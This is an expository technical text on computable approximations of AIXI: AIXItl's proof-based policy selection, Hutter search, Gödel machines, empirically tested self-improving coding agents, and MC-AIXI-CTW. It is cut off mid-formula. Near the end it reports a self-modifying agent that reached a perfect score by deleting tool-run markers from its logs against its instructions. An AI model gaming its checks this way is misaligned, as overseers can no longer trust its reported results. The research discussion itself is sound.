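Hutter's first paper gave the setup time as l_P · 2^l_P, which would be a hundred times shorter here. His briefer account from later that year, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000), includes the additional factor of l_P.

Seventeen minutes is far less than the 36,000 years that the agent with the bounded mixture needed for one action, because the branches of the plan no longer multiply the computation time. However, one million steps now have to suffice for a program's entire decision, including its planning and its claim about its own value, whereas in the bounded mixture they only had to suffice for one prediction by one environment program.

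AIXItl also needs a lot of storage, because each program keeps its working data from one cycle to the next. If each of 2^20 programs writes one bit per step, they fill about 130 gigabytes in the first cycle alone.

The setup takes as long as about 10^22 cycles, so the time per cycle is a poor measure of how long AIXItl would take in practice. Hutter acknowledges this and notes that l_P is typically much greater than l, because a proof of VA(p) has to contain a description of p. Even l_P = 100 is unrealistically small, since 100 bits hold about 12 characters of ordinary text, too few to write out the condition. With l_P = 1,000, the setup would take about 10^307 steps.

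Raising the length limit has a similar effect on each cycle. A 1,000-bit program is about as long as two lines of text, and running all programs up to that length for one million steps each would also take about 10^307 steps.

In principle, a long enough setup can do work that would be far too slow within a cycle. Hutter's example is decrypting a message encoded with RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a large number. A program with the factors built in can decrypt the message quickly. If the limits on program length and proof length are high enough, the setup will find such a program, and AIXItl can then use it in every cycle. Hutter adds that no practical setup time would be long enough for this.

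In the shorter account, Hutter suggests that a direct implementation of AIXItl might still succeed in toy environments, such as the prisoner's dilemma. He points to Levin search, which solves problems by running all candidate programs and giving more time to shorter ones. Its running time has the same factor of 2^l, yet researchers have applied it successfully to a variety of problems. However, the comparison covers only the computation time per cycle. AIXItl must first search for proofs, while basic Levin search does not need to, because it is for problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

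Hutter compares AIXItl to human thinking. A person considers several possible reactions, estimates the consequences of each as well as time allows, and picks the best. AIXItl differs in requiring rigorous proofs of its estimates and finding them by blind search. A cleverer search could use heuristics, genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers to find good programs and prove VA(p) for them. But Hutter concedes that this only moves the problem of AI to another level, because finding good programs and proofs efficiently requires intelligence.

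## What AIXItl's proofs guarantee and what they miss

AIXItl's optimality theorem compares the reward estimates that programs output, not the reward that AIXItl earns. Hutter discusses several ways these estimates can differ from the reward earned.

### Good policies with weak claims

A program can act well without being able to prove it. In the earlier example, the cautious program had the better policy but lost to the confident one because it could not justify a high enough claim in time.

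Hutter acknowledges that justifying a good action may take unreasonably long, but he doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, any policy produces good actions by a process completely separate from justifying them. A chess program, for example, usually picks a move because it has compared the positions that might follow. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn such a justification into a reasonable estimate of the policy's value quickly enough.

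This concession greatly weakens the reply. The judgement that White is a pawn ahead helps a chess program choose a move, but it is not a lower bound on expected reward under ξ. To get one, the program would have to determine which environment programs fit the history and how well its own future moves would do in them. A neural network trained on the games of strong players may output a good move without comparing any positions.

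Hutter also says that AIXItl is inferior to human thinking only in computation time, not in output quality. He adds that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, given more time by a very large constant factor. Both statements hold only if the best programs can claim high values for their actions and have short enough proofs of VA(p), the condition that a program never overrates itself.

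### Switching between programs

A valid claim is a lower bound on the reward the agent would receive if it kept following the same program, but AIXItl commits to a program for only one cycle.

In this invented example, two steps remain, the environment is known for certain, and rewards are added up. The planter sows at the first step and harvests at the second, for rewards of 0 and 0.8. The gatherer earns 0.1 at each step.

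| Program | Claim at the first step | Claim at the second step | Total reward if followed throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planter | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gatherer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The planter would still harvest at the second step, but it can't finish checking its claim in time, so it claims 0. AIXItl sows, receives nothing, then switches to the gatherer and receives 0.1. It earns less than either program would have earned alone, although every claim was valid.

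This could not happen if VA(p) also required that a program's claim never exceed the expected next reward plus the program's own expected claim at the next step. AIXItl would then switch only to programs whose claims were at least as high as what remained of the original claim, so AIXItl's expected reward would be at least the winning claim. The planter violates this condition because its claim is 0.8, while its expected next reward and expected next claim are both 0.

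Another problem with switching, according to Hutter, is that programs must be able to continue what other programs have started. A program may steer the environment into a situation that only it handles well, and a different program may then be able to take over only between loosely connected episodes. In chess, continuing another player's game is usually very difficult, but a better player can easily take over for the next game. Hutter expects no problem when episodes are independent, and perhaps none when they are separate enough. In an environment without such breaks, a program that gains control early may keep it even if another would have done better from a fresh start.

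### The Gödel prior

Hutter notes that for some efficient programs, VA(p) may be true but have no proof, or only proofs longer than the limit l_P. Leike proves that on some universal machines, no program has a proof of VA(p).

The construction relies on a program doing nothing until a machine runs it, so a proof about the program's outputs is also a proof about the machine. Leike uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the natural numbers, and assumes that it is consistent.

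1. Let q be a program that lists all the theorems of PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. Since PA is consistent, q runs forever. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove this.
2. Take an ordinary universal machine U and build a new machine U′. At step k of the interaction, U′ first runs q for k steps. If q has not halted, U′ runs the given program exactly as U would. If q has halted, U′ outputs a claim of 2 instead.
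3. Because q never halts, U′ gives the same outputs as U for every program, so U′ is universal too.
4. Values never exceed 1, and PA can prove this. It can therefore also prove that if q halts, VA(p) is false for every program p.
5. Suppose PA could prove VA(p) for some program p. Together with the previous step, this would prove that q never halts, and so that PA is consistent. This is impossible, so PA proves VA(p) for no program.

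The set of admitted programs is therefore empty for all values of t, l and l_P, and AIXItl has no program to follow. Even a program that always claims 0 is excluded. Its proof is trivial on U, but a proof on U′ would have to show that the machine never replaces the 0 with a 2. Checking each claim in its own cycle doesn't help, because the machine could still replace the output after the check.

PA can prove that the two machines agree at any particular step. For step 1,000, the proof can simply write out the first 1,000 steps of q. But VA(p) covers infinitely many steps, so it can't be proved this way. If an agent had a fixed lifetime of a million steps and VA(p) covered only those, the method would work, but writing out a million steps of q would require a very high l_P, and the setup time grows exponentially with l_P.

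The name "Gödel prior" is slightly misleading, since U and U′ assign the same probabilities. They therefore define the same mixture ξ and the same AIXI, and the change of machine affects only the proofs. Leike points out that AIXItl also suffers from machines that do change AIXI's behaviour. One of these, which gives AIXI an "indifference prior", reads the first bits of each environment program as a key and uses it to scramble the agent's actions before passing them on. Every key has the same weight, so on average the percepts do not depend on the actions. If the key covers all the steps that count towards the value, every policy is optimal.

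### What a stronger proof system would repair

A stronger proof system can avoid the problem for any one machine of this kind. If we add the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA, the new system can prove that q never halts and that U′ always agrees with U. A short addition then turns any proof of VA(p) for U into a proof for U′.

But the stronger system cannot prove its own consistency, and a machine that searches for contradictions in that system would block it too. Leike notes that the theorem extends to all formal systems that cannot prove their own consistency. No usable system is therefore safe on every universal machine. A designer who chooses the machine first can avoid the problem by leaving out the search for contradictions. The theorem shows only that universality does not guarantee that AIXItl works, which leaves open whether it fails on ordinary machines.

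Adding axioms is also risky, because a false axiom may let AIXItl admit programs whose value estimates are too high. In the worst case, the system becomes inconsistent and proves every statement, including VA(p) for a program p that always outputs the highest possible value estimate.

No system can prove every true instance of VA(p) without also proving false ones, whatever the machine. Let pₙ be a program that claims 0 until program n halts and 2 from then on. VA(pₙ) is true exactly when program n never halts. If such a system existed, a computer could solve the halting problem by running program n while searching for a proof of VA(pₙ).

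The missing proofs don't reduce AIXItl's reward in this case. If program n never halts, the value claimed by pₙ is always 0, and a simpler program with the same outputs does have a proof. AIXItl loses reward only if no program of similar length and speed both acts equally well and has a short enough proof. Nobody has shown how often this happens.

### Whether AIXItl converges to AIXI

In 2003, Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as t, l and l_P grow. Leike states that it does not, but gives no proof beyond the Gödel prior. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) includes a convergence theorem for AIXItl. According to Wyeth and Hutter, lower semicomputable values can be used to show this convergence, "depending on the strength of the proof system". They cite Leike's discussion of the Gödel prior for that condition,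 so they treat the prior as limiting the theorem rather than refuting it.

An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose ξ(h) is 1/1,000, the best policy that starts by going left has a value of 0.8, and the best one that starts by going right has a value of 0.6. A program that goes right can then validly claim at most 0.0006. Programs that go left and approximate the best value from below can make claims arbitrarily close to 0.0008. Once the limits are high enough for AIXItl to admit a program that goes left and claims 0.0007, no program that goes right can make the highest claim. AIXItl then goes left after this history at those limits and all higher ones.

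The argument requires lower semicomputable values because the claims have to approach 0.0008 from below. It also requires a proof system strong enough to prove VA(p) for the approximating programs. That system must prove no false instance of VA(p), since otherwise a program that goes right could claim too high a value. The argument fails on U′ because PA is not strong enough there.

If two actions are equally good, AIXItl may keep switching between them as the limits rise, but its loss still approaches zero. The problem with dropped plans also disappears as the limits rise. In the planter example, high enough limits would allow a program that can still prove a claim close to 0.8 at the second step. The value from the start depends mostly on the finitely many histories up to the effective horizon, so high enough limits bring AIXItl's value from the start close to AIXI's.

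The factor ξ(h) is essential here. Leike's version of VA(p) omits it, so provable claims must be lower than the true value after some histories. A program that goes right could then have the highest provable claim, however high the limits are. Leike's statement is therefore more plausible for that version than for Hutter's.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. AIXItl fails to converge for some combinations of universal machine and proof system, as the Gödel prior shows. It does converge with Hutter's version of VA(p) and a suitable combination, so Leike's statement is too strong if it is meant to cover all cases.

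Convergence for each history doesn't imply that any one choice of limits is high enough for all histories. With a constant discount factor, no computable policy is ε-optimal after every history. AIXItl is computable for any fixed limits, so there are always histories after which it is not ε-optimal.

### Stopping the anytime algorithm instead

Leike also calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and prefers to run the anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI with a time limit. This algorithm doesn't use proofs, so the Gödel prior doesn't prevent it from working. As the time limit rises, its action after any given history eventually becomes ε-optimal, whichever universal machine defines ξ.

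This also works with negative rewards, because the algorithm only needs values to be limit computable. Negative rewards are a more serious problem for AIXItl. The value is then generally not lower semicomputable, so there may be no sequence of valid claims that approaches it.

AIXItl can run a version of the shortened anytime algorithm, Hutter's program that approximates the best value from below and stops after i steps. A designer could prove VA(p) for this program by hand and run it alone. This would need no setup and take at most t steps per cycle instead of about 2^l · t, and the program's claims would still be valid.

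The designer would lose any higher claims that other programs could prove, such as the confident program's claim about an environment too slow to run.

AIXItl may also do better when both agents get the same number of computation steps per action. With l = 20 and t = one million, AIXItl uses about 10^12 steps per cycle. Suppose there are two actions and four percepts, and the anytime algorithm plans m cycles ahead in round m. Even at one step per branch, it would reach only about round 13, because 8^13 is 5.5 × 10^11. By then it would have run just 13 environment programs for 13 steps each. A designer could increase the depth more slowly to leave more time for running programs, and the algorithm would still converge. But planning one more cycle ahead would still multiply the planning time by eight, whereas AIXItl's programs can use any shortcut that fits within t steps.

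Including the setup reverses this comparison. With l_P = 100, the setup takes 1.3 × 10^34 steps. Spread over a million actions, that many steps would allow brute-force planning to a depth of 17 with every environment program of up to 20 bits, each running for a million steps. Many agents could share one setup, since the admitted programs don't depend on any agent's experience. But each additional bit of proof length more than doubles the number of setup steps.

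With either method, the user can't tell how close the agent comes to the best possible value. The shortened anytime algorithm has no error bound. AIXItl has a proved lower bound on ξ(h) · V, not on V itself, and in general no computer can determine ξ(h) to a known accuracy.

Leike suggests speeding up the anytime algorithm with Hutter search, which also searches through proofs but looks for proofs that a faster program computes the same result.

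## Proof search for faster programs and for self-modification

AIXItl searches for proofs about the reward a program will earn. A computer can also search for proofs that one program does the same job as another in less time, or that an agent would gain by rewriting its own code. Both approaches build on Levin search, which needs no proofs.

### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, takes a function g and a value x and looks for a y with g(y) = x. If g multiplies two numbers, for example, y is a pair of factors of x, which is hard to find but easy to check. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the total time, and checks every output. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1.

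Suppose there are only four programs:

| Program | Length | Share of time | Steps it needs, including the check | Total steps when it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1/2 | runs forever | never |
| B | 2 bits | 1/4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| C | 3 bits | 1/8 | 100 | 800 |
| D | 3 bits | 1/8 | 10, but its answer is wrong | 80 |

The check rejects D's answer after 80 steps, and the search ends after 800 steps with C's answer. In general, the search takes at most 2^|p| times as long as any program p that finds a solution (Hutter, 2002, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*). This factor doesn't grow with x, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10^30.

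Levin search cannot find a good policy for an agent, because there is no quick way to check whether a policy is good. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that testing a single policy could take the agent's entire life.

### Hutter search

Hutter search speeds up any given program p\* by doing three jobs at once:

- It spends 10% of its time listing proofs. Whenever a proof shows that a program p has the same output as p\* for every input x and takes at most t_p(x) steps, it adds p and t_p to a list.
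- It spends another 10% calculating the time bounds on the list for the current input, dividing the time as in Levin search. It selects the program with the lowest bound so far.
- It spends the remaining 80% running the selected program for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, starting afresh each time, until a run finishes.

For every program p that has such a proof, Hutter search computes p\*(x) within

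5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps. The factor 5 comes from the restarts. The run that succeeds is at most twice as long as t_p(x), and all the runs together are at most twice as long as that one. This makes 4 · t_p(x) steps, which take up 80% of the total time.

The constants depend on p but not on x. If L is the length of the proof in bits, then

d_p = 40 · 2^(|p| + |t_p|) and c_p = 40 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)

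For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10^309 steps, even if we take O(L²) to be just L². Hutter concedes that these bounds are "tremendous". If we need to compute the same function repeatedly, the search can keep its list of programs and spend the c_p steps only once.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. If some algorithm provably needs only d · n² log n steps, Hutter search needs at most about 5d · n² log n plus a constant, even if nobody has discovered that algorithm. The guarantee covers only programs with proofs. Without this restriction, there might be no fastest program to match, because Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have an endless series of faster and faster programs.

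To apply this to AIXI, as Leike suggests, let p\* be the anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI, stopped after a fixed number of rounds. A simple version might rerun every environment program from the first step for each branch of its plan. A program that stores the intermediate states chooses the same actions, and the proof that it does should be fairly short. After 1,000 steps of interaction, with eight branches per step and a planning depth of 10, it would run the simulations roughly 900 times faster. Hutter also describes a version for continuous streams of input and output, which suits an agent that receives percepts one at a time.

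Unlike AIXItl, Hutter search always has a program to run, because it starts with p\*. Even if the proof system proved nothing useful, as under the Gödel prior, the agent would still act. But Hutter search only reproduces the actions of p\*, including its mistakes. The agent improves only if the designer uses the time saved to run more rounds.

The equivalence must also hold for every history. Schmidhuber objects that this requires proving more than necessary, since an agent only needs a good action for the history it actually has.

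### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, looks for proofs that changing its own program would increase its expected utility. The machine can also change its proof searcher, which is part of that program, whereas AIXItl and Hutter search have fixed proof searchers.

The machine's initial software has two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver interacts with the environment by any method, perhaps AIXItl. Meanwhile, the proof searcher looks for a useful rewrite. It starts from axioms that describe

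- the hardware and the initial software, including the proof searcher
- the costs of computation and the rewards
- what the designer knows about the environment
- the rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function, for example the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

Putting a description of the software inside the software is not circular, since a program can print its own code.

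AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a certain length. The Gödel machine's initial searcher instead runs programs that write proofs, and divides its time among them as in Levin search. A short program can write a long proof, so this search may be much faster. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the machine's current memory contents, so they cannot insert a false step. They also write a candidate program, called switchprog, that would rewrite the machine's code.

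The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem of the form

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the expected utility, and switchbit determines whether the machine runs switchprog at time t₁ or continues as before. If enough time remains before t₁, the machine sets switchbit to 1 and transfers control to switchprog, which may rewrite everything, including the proof searcher.

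Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, running switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This holds because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes any better rewrites the unchanged machine would find later.

In this invented example, the machine has 1,000 steps left and currently earns 1 per step. It could rewrite itself in 10 steps and raise its reward to 2 per step. The proof searcher needs another 100 steps to find a better rewrite, which takes no time to carry out and raises the reward to 5 per step.

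| Choice | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 100 steps at 1, then 900 at 5 | 4,600 |
| Make the first rewrite and delete the proof searcher | 10 steps at 0, then 990 at 2 | 1,980 |
| Make the first rewrite and keep the proof searcher | 10 steps at 0, 100 at 2, then 890 at 5 | 4,650 |

The target theorem is true only for the rewrite that keeps the proof searcher. A greedy machine that compared only rewards per step would have accepted either rewrite.

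"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite, or that its searcher will consider the best ones. Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because consistent axioms can still be false, and the machine might then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a self-improving program as equivalent to the Gödel machine, with the same guarantee. Its axioms and utility function also come from outside.

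A machine can't compute an incomputable function by rewriting its own code, either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that the proof searcher and all its rewrites are part of one larger computation, which a fixed program can simulate. A Gödel machine therefore cannot compute values under ξ in general. But it doesn't need to, because a proof can show which of two values is higher without determining either.

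### Useful rewrites without proofs

Schmidhuber acknowledges that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that in some environments it can never prove a target theorem. One source of doubt about such proofs is Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life faces only finitely many events. Some rewrites are also easy to justify. If one doubles the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead, a proof may not need to calculate the machine's utility.

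Schmidhuber also replies more generally that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply is much less convincing, because engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but cannot prove useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI agent that writes software. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. No known axioms describe a language model well enough to prove whether the tool will help.

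### Approving a successor that reasons the same way

A rewritten machine may rewrite itself again, so a proof that the first rewrite is useful has to take the later ones into account. Suppose the new machine will also act only on proofs from the same axioms. All its later rewrites will then have proofs, but the natural argument that they are useful also assumes that whatever the axioms prove is true, which the axioms themselves cannot prove. By Löb's theorem of 1955, a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

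Hutter search has a similar limit. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with observing that the proof system inside Hutter search cannot prove that Hutter search computes the same function as p\*. Such a proof would also show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hutter search can therefore never add itself to its own list of programs.

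Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites will not be destructive because the machine makes its first rewrite only after proving it useful, with all later rewrites taken into account. This holds if the axioms are true, but it does not show that the machine can find such a proof.

One partial solution is for the new machine to use weaker axioms, which the old machine's axioms can prove reliable. But each generation would then be weaker than the last. If the designer starts with ten extra axioms, each stating that the basic axioms together with the earlier extra ones are reliable, this works for ten generations.

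The new machine could also accept only proofs up to a certain length. The old machine can then list all of them and confirm each conclusion separately, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But for proofs of up to 1,000 bits, the list could have about 10^301 entries.

A rewrite that changes only the problem solver may avoid the difficulty, because the machine has the same proof searcher whether or not it makes the change. Schmidhuber also suggests a probabilistic Gödel machine, whose theorems hold only with a certain probability. Such a machine avoids some consistency problems, but he does not show that it could approve its successors.

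### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) of Zhang and colleagues replaces proofs with tests. It improves coding agents, which consist of a language model and the code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agents rewrite this code but not the model.

The DGM starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement to a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

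The DGM estimates an agent's worth from the share α of tasks it solves and the number n of its working children. The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20%, so weak agents keep a chance of producing better ones.

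After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python software. The first agent had solved 20%. The DGM's changes included more precise file editing and multiple attempts at each task. Without the archive, the score reached only 23%. The score reached 39% when the first agent made all the changes, so the improved agents were also better at improving agents.

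#### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that agents which score well will also produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the DGM's estimate for each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only 0.29.

Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent X solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 8 of 40, while agent Y solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 28 of 40. X itself scored higher, but its pooled score is 28% (14/50), while Y's is 64% (32/50). The HGM would usually choose Y as the next parent, but it chooses partly at random so that agents with few results can still be chosen. Pooling raised the correlation with the best later scores to 0.78,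 measured after Wang and colleagues excluded the results most closely related to those scores.

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true expected score of the best future descendant could imitate a Gödel machine. But they assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proving things uses no resources. The original Gödel machine has only one life, and its proof search takes time it could have spent earning rewards. The theorem also requires the true expected score, which the HGM only estimates.

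#### Successors in 2026

The DGM uses a fixed method to turn test logs into instructions. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents rewrite the self-improvement procedure, and extends the approach beyond programming.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates an agent's worth as the HGM does, but gives the agent more evidence when it rewrites itself. The agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt at one task with an attempt by an agent from another branch of the family tree. With the same number of tests and rewrites, the Mendel machine scored 93.2% on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, compared with 77.9% for the HGM.

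| System | Language model in the tests | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| DGM | o3-mini | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| HGM | GPT-5-mini | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| HGM | GPT-5-mini | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
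| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the language models and the initial agents differ. When both systems started from the same initial agent and were tested on 60 tasks, the HGM solved 56.7% and the DGM 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The HGM had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 CPU-hours while the DGM used 1,231.

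### What a test score does not guarantee

A valid claim in AIXItl never exceeds the true value on its scale, but a test score can be too high by luck, and the highest of many scores probably is. If 50 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, the highest of their scores on 60 tasks will average about 64%. The DGM reduces this error by testing its most promising agents on more tasks.

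*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets an explicit limit on the probability of accepting a change that is not an improvement. The method accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test on fresh data, and each test is stricter than the last. If the total permitted error probability is 5%, the k-th test may have an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test and about 0.05% for the tenth. Every accepted change is then a real improvement on the chosen measure with a probability of at least 95%. In simulations that instead accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that was not an improvement.

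This certainty requires a lot of data. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple version of the test, about 8,100 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of accepting a first change that raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. For the tenth change, the number is about 13,100. Other tests may need fewer, but 60 tasks are far too few to confirm an improvement of this size. The guarantee is also weaker than the Gödel machine's, because the test compares only the scores of the old and new versions, not everything each would go on to do. The guarantee holds only if the system cannot rewrite the test.

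An agent's score also applies only to the kind of task it was tested on. The agent that the HGM developed on Polyglot scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, down from its ancestor's 16.7%. The Mendel machine's agent improved to 26.7% there, so the loss is not inevitable.

Finally, an agent may raise its score without doing what the designers wanted. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had never run. The code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring program detected invented results by looking for these markers in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log, although its instructions forbade changing them. The scoring program was hidden from the agents while they rewrote themselves, and they cheated more often when they could see it. *Recursive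 Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that also accepts a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

Requiring a proof would not necessarily prevent such cheating. If the formal utility function had rewarded the absence of these markers from the model's text, a Gödel machine could have proved that removing them was useful. Proofs have a clearer advantage where a test cannot be repeated. The DGM can restore a coding task to its initial state and let another agent try, but an agent like AIXI has only one history, and a bad rewrite may make it lose rewards it can never recover.

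## Estimating values by sampling in a smaller model class

An agent that cannot repeat its history can still try out a policy in simulation if it has a model that a computer can run. MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver developed between 2009 and 2011, works this way. It replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple statistical models. It also samples possible futures at random instead of computing expectimax exactly, which takes time that grows exponentially with the depth of the plan. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes the agent as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

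### Prediction suffix trees

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. A prediction suffix tree specifies which recent bits to use. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit was 1, but the last two bits if it was 0. This tree has three leaves, for histories ending in 1, 00 and 10, and each leaf has its own probability that the next bit is 1. Every tree is limited to the last D bits.

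The Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimator learns the probability at each leaf by counting. After a zeros and b ones in a given context, the estimated probability of another 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

The first estimate is therefore 1/2, and after three ones and no zeros it is 7/8. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the successive estimates, so a 0 followed by a 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

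Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in ξ. The code for a tree T has a 1 for each branching point and a 0 for each leaf, in order from the root. Leaves at depth D need no symbol because the tree cannot branch there. If the code has ℓ(T) bits, the tree's prior weight is 2^(−ℓ(T)). These weights add up to exactly 1.

### Averaging over all trees at once

There are 5 trees of depth up to 2, 26 of depth up to 3, and about 10^181 of depth up to 10. Context tree weighting (CTW), an algorithm that Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact weighted average over all of them without listing them. It stores the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed each context n of up to D bits. KT(n) is the KT probability of the bits that followed n, and P(n) is the average over all the ways in which a tree could continue from n:

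P(n) = KT(n), if n has D bits

P(n) = ½ · KT(n) + ½ · P(0n) · P(1n), if n is shorter

Here 0n and 1n are the contexts that extend n one bit further into the past. Each factor of ½ corresponds to one bit of the tree's code, which records whether the tree has a leaf at n or branches there. Multiplying P(0n) by P(1n) combines every subtree on one side with every subtree on the other.

Veness and colleagues illustrate the counts with the string 1001 and D = 2. The first two bits only provide a starting context. The third bit, 0, follows 10, so it adds to the counts for the contexts "10", "0" and the empty context, which matches at every position. The fourth bit, 1, follows 00, so it adds to the counts for "00", "0" and the empty context.

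| Context n | Bits that followed it | KT(n) | P(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/16 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| empty | 0, 1 | 1/8 | ½ · 1/8 + ½ · 3/16 · 1 = 5/32 |

The last entry is the probability of the two bits under the whole mixture. The same calculation gives 1/2 for the third bit alone, so before the fourth bit arrived, the mixture predicted that it would be a 1 with probability (5/32)/(1/2) = 5/16.

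Summing over the five trees confirms this. The tree without branches has a weight of 1/2 and gives the two bits a probability of 1/8. The other four trees have a weight of 1/8 each. Two of them do not distinguish 00 from 10 and also give the bits a probability of 1/8. The other two distinguish them and give 1/4. The weighted total is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/16 = 5/32. After the two bits, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two trees that distinguish 00 from 10 from 25% to 40%.

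A new bit changes the counts only for the D + 1 contexts that match the end of the history. The algorithm updates P for these contexts, from longest to shortest, and leaves its other values unchanged. With D = 10, it updates 11 contexts to average over 10^181 trees. The time per bit does not grow with the length of the history.

### From bits to percepts

An agent needs to predict its percepts but not its own actions. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore adds the bits of each action to the context without updating any counts. The version in the longer 2010 paper has a separate context tree for each percept bit, and the trees for later bits also use the earlier bits of the same percept. A maze with 4 observation bits and 5 reward bits therefore needs nine trees.

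The depth D also limits the agent's memory. Veness and colleagues often set D to 96 bits. In their smallest grid world, where one cycle takes 4 bits, the agent can remember 24 cycles. In their version of Pac-Man, where one cycle takes 26 bits, it can remember fewer than four.

In exchange, the probabilities are computable, because every suffix tree always predicts another percept and the recursion covers every tree in the class. The value of a computable policy over a fixed number of steps is therefore also computable, as it is with the bounded mixture ξ^tl, but calculating it exactly would still take too long.

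### Estimating values from simulated futures

The planner, ρUCT, adapts a method of Monte Carlo tree search that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006 and that worked well in programs for the board game Go. It builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the current history. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, the planner chooses actions by a selection rule and draws percepts at random from the mixture until it reaches a history that is not yet in the tree.
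2. It adds this history to the tree.
3. From there it performs a rollout, choosing actions at random and drawing percepts from the mixture until the future is m steps long.
4. For every history and action on the path, it updates the average of the total rewards that followed. If the average was 3 after four visits and the new simulation yields 8, the new average is 4.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

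The selection rule has to concentrate on promising actions without giving up too early on the others. It picks the action a with the highest value of

V̂(ha) + C · √(ln T(h) / T(ha))

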